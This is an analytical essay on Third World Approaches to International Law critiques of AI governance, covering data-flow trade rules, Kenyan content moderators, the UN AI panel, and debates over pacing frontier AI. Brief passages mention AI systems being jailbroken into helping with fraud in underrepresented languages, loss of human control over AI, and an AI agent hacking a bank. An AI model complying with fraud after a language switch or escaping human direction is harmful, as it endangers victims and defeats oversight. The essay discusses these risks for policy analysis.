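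African governments have written their own data-flow clause. The Digital Trade Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area, adopted in February 2024, requires them to allow data transfers for digital trade, a narrower purpose than the general conduct of business in DEPA. An annex also encourages shared regional data centres and transfer mechanisms suited to groups such as small businesses and Indigenous peoples. Effoduh and Mudeyi see the free trade area as a way to bring African perspectives into AI governance. Its protocol suggests that African governments are willing to share data with one another, though perhaps not with everyone.

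Rangel and colleagues, who criticise digital trade rules on behalf of consumers and regulators, show how much those rules can vary between agreements. The 2019 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada prohibits restrictions on data transfers and allows exceptions only if they pass a strict necessity test. Governments have failed in 46 of 48 attempts to use the WTO exceptions on which that test is based, though those disputes covered trade generally and are weak evidence of how a data case would end. The South American bloc Mercosur adopted a more flexible rule on transfers in 2021, but it also forbids requirements to store data locally.

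Two recent American deals offer better evidence of inequality. Malaysia promised to ensure data transfers with the United States "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections", and Cambodia made a similar promise. The United States promised neither country the same, and since April 2025 it has restricted transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive data to countries it considers a threat. Rangel and colleagues read the deals as one-sided duties to let data flow freely. The duties are one-sided, although the words "appropriate protections" leave Malaysia some room for a privacy law. The deals therefore fit the TWAIL argument much better than Data Free Flow with Trust, which is non-binding and has the same terms for every country.

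### Investment treaties and intellectual property

Chimni's argument from the 2000s about property rules reappears in Effoduh and Mudeyi. They write that bilateral investment treaties prevent governments from passing laws that could reduce foreign companies' profits, such as data protection laws.

A parliament can still pass a law on data or labour when the state is bound by an investment treaty. An investor who sues must show that the state broke a promise in the treaty, for example by taking property without compensation. Lost profit alone is not enough. But a government may drop a law because it fears the cost of defending it, which lawyers call "regulatory chill". This effect is hard to measure because researchers cannot observe laws that governments never propose.

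Effoduh and Mudeyi cite no case in which an investor used a treaty to challenge a data law. The best-known technology dispute, which Huawei brought against Sweden in 2022, concerns the company's exclusion from 5G networks rather than a data law. By 2023, 162 countries had data laws, and about three-quarters of all countries put conditions on sending data abroad. Kenya and Nigeria, the essay's main national examples, both have such laws. Neither has an investment treaty with the United States, but both have one with the Netherlands, so an American company might be able to bring a claim through a Dutch subsidiary.

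Their claim about intellectual property is sounder, but it concerns finished products more than raw data. The WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, requires members to protect software and trade secrets, so a company can keep a model and the dataset used to build it to itself. TRIPS does not give the company ownership of the facts or voices in the recordings. The poorest WTO members, including many African countries but not Kenya or Nigeria, need not apply most of the agreement until July 2034.

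### Free Basics and Nigerian data law

Free Basics was a Facebook service that gave mobile users free access to a small selection of websites, including Facebook. Effoduh and Mudeyi call it a data-harvesting operation and suggest that investment treaties limited what African governments could do about it.

In February 2016 India's telecoms regulator banned operators from charging different prices for different online content, and Facebook withdrew Free Basics from the country within days. The regulator relied on pricing rules and the principle that networks should treat all content equally, so it did not need a theory of data sovereignty. India's success does not prove that a smaller country could have done the same, since India had a huge market, a large domestic campaign against Free Basics and no investment treaty with the United States.

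Egypt is a closer test because it does have an investment treaty with the United States. It stopped Free Basics at the end of 2015, and no investment claim by Facebook became public. Its motive may have been much harder to defend, since Reuters reported in 2016, citing unnamed sources, that Egypt blocked the service after Facebook refused to let the government use it for surveillance.

The essay also presents the Nigeria Data Protection Regulation of 2019 as an example of resistance, claiming that it requires companies to store certain data in Nigeria. It seems to confuse the regulation with separate government guidelines on local content in information technology, which do contain requirements to host data in Nigeria. The regulation sets conditions for sending personal data abroad, much as Kenya's rules do. The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023, now the country's main data law, also permits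 transfers under conditions.

Storing data locally would give Nigeria less control than Effoduh and Mudeyi hope. An American court or agency can order a parent company to produce data the company controls, wherever the servers are. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Regulatory Command Asymmetry* argues that such an order takes effect regardless of what Nigeria tells the local subsidiary, while Nigeria has no comparable way to reach the American parent. This is a stronger legal argument for the TWAIL critique than the passage on investment treaties because it identifies a specific power that the United States has and Nigeria lacks.

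### Data workers in Kenya

The separation between a parent company and a local business also matters for labour. Effoduh and Mudeyi describe employees of Kenyan contractors who review disturbing material for low pay and with too little psychological support. They treat two kinds of work as one. Content moderators decide whether posts should stay on a platform, while data labellers mark examples from which an AI system learns. The outsourcing company Sama did both in Nairobi. TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama's workers earned about $1.32 to $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

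The main lawsuits concern moderation for Facebook. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2022, and more than 180 moderators brought another case in 2023 after losing their jobs. They alleged unlawful dismissal and inadequate protection of their mental health, among other things. Meta replied that it did not employ them and that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that the cases against Meta could proceed in Kenya, but it did not decide whether Meta owed the workers compensation.

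These are claims under Kenyan constitutional and employment law. Effoduh and Mudeyi blame international labour law for neglecting workers in the Global South, but the immediate obstacle for these moderators was a contract under which their employer was in Nairobi and the client in California. Kenyan courts let the cases go ahead, but a bill before legislators in 2024 proposed to shield the foreign clients of outsourcing companies from such claims.

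International law could help by setting a common minimum standard for labour protection, since a company can move work from Kenya to a country with weaker protection. In June 2025, members of the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, decided to draft a binding convention on platform work. Final negotiations are scheduled for June 2026. The convention would bind only countries that ratify it, and it would need to cover outsourcing to help people like the Nairobi moderators, who worked for a contractor and did not find their jobs through an app.

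### Data sovereignty and surveillance

Naz Modirzadeh, a Harvard law professor who shares TWAIL's view of colonial history, objects that TWAIL scholars have never settled their view of the Third World state. They distrust it, often with good reason. But international law still depends on states to make and enforce it, and TWAIL scholars have neither explained when to work through the Third World state nor found another body to replace it.

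The objection is especially strong for data. Onnoghen-Theophilus equates permanent sovereignty with "cyber sovereignty", which *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) explains is a term Russia and China use for strict national control of the internet. Storing data locally can help police investigate crime or a tax office audit a foreign company, but it can also help a government find its critics. Effoduh and Mudeyi warn that AI surveillance in Africa and Asia serves domestic elites as well as foreign powers. Yet they ask for regulation that is both "human rights-centered and sovereignty-driven" without saying which should prevail when human rights and sovereignty conflict.

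TWAIL authors can reply by citing Resolution 1803, which they already invoke. It gives sovereignty over resources to peoples as well as nations and requires that this sovereignty be used for the people's well-being. A government could therefore invoke the resolution against a foreign company that takes data on unfair terms, but not to justify reading journalists' messages. Anghie and Chimni have long argued that defending Third World peoples sometimes means supporting their state and sometimes criticising it. Applying that position to data would require courts or regulators that can overrule the government. The resolution creates no such body, and a government intent on surveillance has little reason to set one up.

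## How mainstream AI governance responds, and whether the North–South division holds

No one in mainstream AI governance appears to have answered TWAIL by name. Modirzadeh criticises the school for its ambivalence about the Third World state and for lacking a method of representing the "voices" of the Global South, but in an article about international law in general. UN officials, governments and AI researchers have responded to the same complaints when others made them. Some offer the excluded countries a place in the discussion. Others argue that rules for the few leading developers are the most urgent because the worst dangers of AI would reach every country.

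### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Secretary-General Guterres (2026) promised that the panel would let all member states "engage on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

According to the UN's *FAQ*, the panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and were chosen from more than 2,600 applicants in over 140 countries. Nineteen are women, and the limit of two members per country also applies to the United States and China. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions (South Centre, 2026). They elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

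The panel's membership is much broader than that of the Council of Europe's treaty talks, in which no African state took part, but its powers are much more limited. It reports each year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and can choose subjects for shorter briefs. It cannot set rules or prescribe policy, and its remit excludes military AI.

The Global Dialogue has no regulatory power either. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reports that it first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that Guterres later said 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. He presumably meant meetings devoted to AI, since all UN member states had already adopted the Global Digital Compact, which has a chapter on AI.

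The speeches in Geneva showed that including more countries doesn't settle what the rules should protect. The Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Japan did not mention human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay also spoke for the Group of 77 that month, so the bloc may have left out human rights to get more than 130 governments to agree, and the omission may not reflect a view they all share.

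The bloc that speaks for most of the Global South therefore did not ask for the human rights protection that Effoduh and Mudeyi want alongside sovereignty, but nearly everyone in Geneva wanted access to the technology.

### Help with AI capacity

The panel addressed access in a November 2026 brief on capacity-building, which means helping countries get the skills, computing power, data and institutions they need to use and govern AI. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports some of the brief's figures. About two billion people, or 24% of the world's population, were offline in 2026. In the second quarter, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2% in the Global South.

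Getting people online would not close the gap. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises findings that AI models perform substantially worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them. A chatbot that refuses to help with a fraud in English might therefore comply in another language. The panel suggests that countries build test sets with native speakers so they can check systems themselves.

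The panel also advises most countries not to measure themselves against the leading AI companies. They can build systems for particular tasks, for example in health or agriculture, or adapt open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and modify. The panel says this would enable "sovereign AI", as quoted in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

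That use of the word seems too generous. A university in Accra that downloads an open-weight model can keep its copy even if the developer stops releasing new ones, which makes the university more independent. But the panel also recommends renting computing power, and the owner can raise the price or end the contract. Effoduh and colleagues cite estimates that Africa has about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, and that some 600 million Africans had no electricity in 2022.

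Guterres has proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, according to Schoemaker (2026) in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, but governments have not yet created it. The fund would equal little more than 1% of private investment in AI in 2024, which exceeded $252 billion.

### Png's "paradox of participation"

In 2022 Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, described a "paradox of participation", in which organisers formally include people from the Global South in AI governance but keep control of the resources and priorities. Including more people can then make the process look fairer without changing who decides.

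Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for this pattern in AI evaluation, the testing of models for safety and performance. They studied twelve projects on African languages, users or institutions from 2022 to 2025, asking who designed the tests and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and access to models. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and test questions while outside institutions controlled the rest. Even when Africans led the design, they were at most partly independent unless they also controlled the infrastructure.

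Adan and colleagues' main example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, its staff wrote new tests on fraud and impersonation, translated material into Kiswahili and received credit as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no published record shows Kenya running a model. Adan and colleagues worked from documents, which they acknowledge do not establish whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone.

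The same study only partly supports a division between North and South. Ten institutes, most from rich countries, took part in the joint exercises, and those that led an exercise also ran the models. The EU's AI Office ran tests others had designed. Singapore, a former British colony, was one of the leaders. Control seems to have depended on money, skills and who organised the exercise, and these factors only partly overlap with colonial history.

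Png's paradox partly applies to the UN panel. Its members choose their own subjects and the UN does not review their findings, so they have more control than the Kenyan researchers did. But they can only recommend that someone fund the data and computing power they describe.

### Charity or legal duty

Effoduh and colleagues argue that states with AI capacity have a legal duty to help others acquire it, and that such help is not charity. They derive this duty from two articles of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, read together. In Article 2(1), each party undertakes to work towards the treaty's rights both by itself and through international assistance and cooperation. Article 15 includes everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress.

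A country asking for help would then be making a claim, and a government that refused would have to give it a legal justification. But the covenant does not specify how much any state must give, or to whom, and several wealthy governments have argued in UN negotiations that assistance is only a moral obligation. The duty would bind China, which ratified the covenant in 2001. It would not bind the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, because it signed the covenant but never ratified it.

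Effoduh and colleagues also propose judging a policy by who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a voice in setting standards and whether the policy builds local capacity. A ministry could apply these tests to a cloud company's offer of free computing time without first winning the argument about the covenant.

Southern civil society groups have asked for a different kind of duty. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), published just before the Geneva meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance call on the Dialogue to end "AI extractivism", deal with corporate impunity, design a fair framework for data and invest in public computing power for the world. The two coalitions also want it to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate law that all states share responsibility for a problem,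 but those that did more to cause it and have more means must do more about it.

The climate principle would be hard to transfer to AI. Scientists can measure a country's past emissions, but there is no agreed measure of responsibility for harm from AI. The 1992 climate convention also grouped China with the developing countries, which had lighter duties. The two coalitions blame a handful of American and Chinese corporations, which they say control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. If negotiators copied the climate categories, the Chinese corporations would get the lighter duties.

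### Shared danger and the pace of frontier AI

Some dangers of AI would affect a country whether or not it had a say in the rules. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports Bengio's warning in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, by itself or through malicious users. Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable, or "frontier", models. A rule on how they train and test new models might protect everyone without burdening a hospital in Kenya. On this reasoning, a quick agreement between the United States and China could do more for Malawi than a slow treaty that Malawi had helped write.

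Several proposals in 2026 followed this logic. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested that governments should have the power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

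In September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and possibly a new international institution. The Norwegian government counted 22 leaders in support, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took these calls seriously but warned the UN Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He was concerned that a small number of countries or companies would control access to the technology. This could happen without bad faith. If every developer has to slow down, the leaders keep their lead, and a rich company can pass expensive safety tests more easily than a new one can.

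The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a similar structure. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, but they still have those weapons. The others agreed never to acquire any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India has always refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory. Yet nearly every other state joined, and many are probably safer for it, so an unequal rule can still serve the countries it puts at a disadvantage.

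Effoduh and Mudeyi's essay does not discuss loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. The omission is understandable, since they attribute the harms of AI to the interests of those who control it, and in this scenario nobody would control it. But the omission leaves TWAIL without a position on what has become a central question in AI governance.

A TWAIL account would first have to accept that a restriction may protect Southern peoples even if Northern governments and companies designed it. It could then demand strict terms. Evaluators independent of the developers would have to confirm the danger. The restriction would apply to training more dangerous models and leave other countries free to use existing ones. A company in Bangalore could enter the field by passing the same tests as one in California. Countries without frontier developers would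 vote on whether to continue the restriction, because states that benefit from a temporary privilege are unlikely to end it themselves.

Barbados has made demands of this kind. In November 2026 it hosted an AI safety summit with the UN in Bridgetown. At the summit, its prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. Mottley wanted this to be a condition of the sale. It would give a small state some actual control, though a company might give up a market of under 300,000 people rather than accept. The demand would be more credible if the whole Caribbean made it.

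At the same summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Europe is large enough to enforce such a condition. If it did, companies elsewhere would have to follow principles that 18 governments had endorsed. TWAIL authors already make a similar objection to the spread of European law.

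### Differences within the South

Concern about AI safety extends to the Global South. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. The UN has 193 members, so many of them must have come from the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Bridgetown urged support for keeping frontier models under human control and, in the same set of proposals, for regional pools of AI chips.

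But Southern governments disagree with one another about AI. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate before harm occurs, while President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI to their critical minerals, which give them something to bargain with that Barbados lacks. Southern governments have been just as divided in the talks on autonomous weapons.

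The differences in capability are wider still. China holds 69.7% of the world's AI patents and the United States 14.2%, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. Patents are a poor measure of quality, but Chinese companies also train leading models. Effoduh and colleagues cite one, from DeepSeek, as a hopeful sign for poorer countries because the company reported training it for only about $6 million. By contrast, only 13 African countries had even an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025.

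China has also begun to build institutions. In July 2026 it led the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which has 29 members and promotes cooperation without making rules. The United States leads a rival group, Pax Silica, which coordinates the AI supply chain. Schoemaker points out that such bodies choose their own members, so a state with little to trade has to wait for admission and then accept computing power and standards on terms it did not set, which Schoemaker calls "dependency with better access". The description fits both the World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica.

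India is harder to classify as North or South. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the UN General Assembly that each nation has a right to shape its AI ecosystem with its own models. India could become an ally of poorer countries, another supplier they depend on, or both.

Effoduh and Mudeyi notice part of this problem. They exempt the South's "new economic Global Powers" from their account of exclusion and name the United States and China as the countries that dominate AI. Yet they recommend India's strategy as a model for the rest of the South and do not ask whether countries without India's market and engineers could follow it.

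TWAIL authors can reply that the Third World is a political category, so a country's position may vary from one relationship to another. China is the weaker party when Washington restricts its access to advanced chips, but the stronger one when a Chinese company sells a surveillance system to an African government. This reply is sensible, but if scholars stop counting a country as Third World once it becomes powerful, no success could count against the claim that international law keeps former colonies subordinate. They would need to explain how India, which Britain ruled, and China, on which foreign powers imposed unequal treaties, became so powerful under that law. Size is part of the answer, and so is China's willingness to shut out foreign platforms, an option few smaller countries have.

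### Slobodian on "empire"

The historian Quinn Slobodian objects to the vocabulary of empire in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. Slobodian grants that "empire" can mobilise people against real injustices, but thinks it explains little about technology companies. The word suggests a central power that takes what it wants, but historical empires usually ruled through local authorities and traded with the people they exploited. The comparison also fails to account for users who enjoy their phones or never notice the collection of their data, whereas people could hardly overlook colonial rule.

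Slobodian offers three other terms. A "comprador" is a local intermediary who profits from dealing with the foreign power. "Creole" describes people in the Global North who are both exploited and beneficiaries, because companies harvest their data and their pension funds own shares in those companies. "Counter-colonization" means giving states the practical capacity to use the sovereignty they already have in law. Slobodian's example is Brazil, which has taken legal action against Elon Musk's platform X and promoted domestic data centres.

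Slobodian criticizes writers outside TWAIL who discuss "data colonialism" and digital empires, and TWAIL has a good reply. Anghie's theory concerns the legal techniques that justify unequal treatment, and these techniques do not require central command. Chimni's manifesto already describes Third World elites who share the interests of global capital, in other words, compradors. The term could help explain measures like the Kenyan bill to shield foreign clients from outsourced workers' lawsuits, since the bill would need the votes of Kenyan legislators.

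"Creole" may even strengthen the case for a North–South division. More than half of Americans own shares in technology companies directly or through their pensions, while presumably few content moderators in Nairobi do. South African pension funds are an exception, having long profited from the Chinese internet company Tencent through Naspers, a company listed in Johannesburg.

Counter-colonization is close to what the jurists of the Bandung generation wanted, as Slobodian acknowledges in the title, and it has the same weakness, which is that governments can use the power it gives them against their own citizens. Authoritarian governments have made the most effective attempts to bring the internet under national control. China's Great Firewall helped Baidu and Alibaba grow into rivals of American companies, and the government also uses it to censor what Chinese citizens read.
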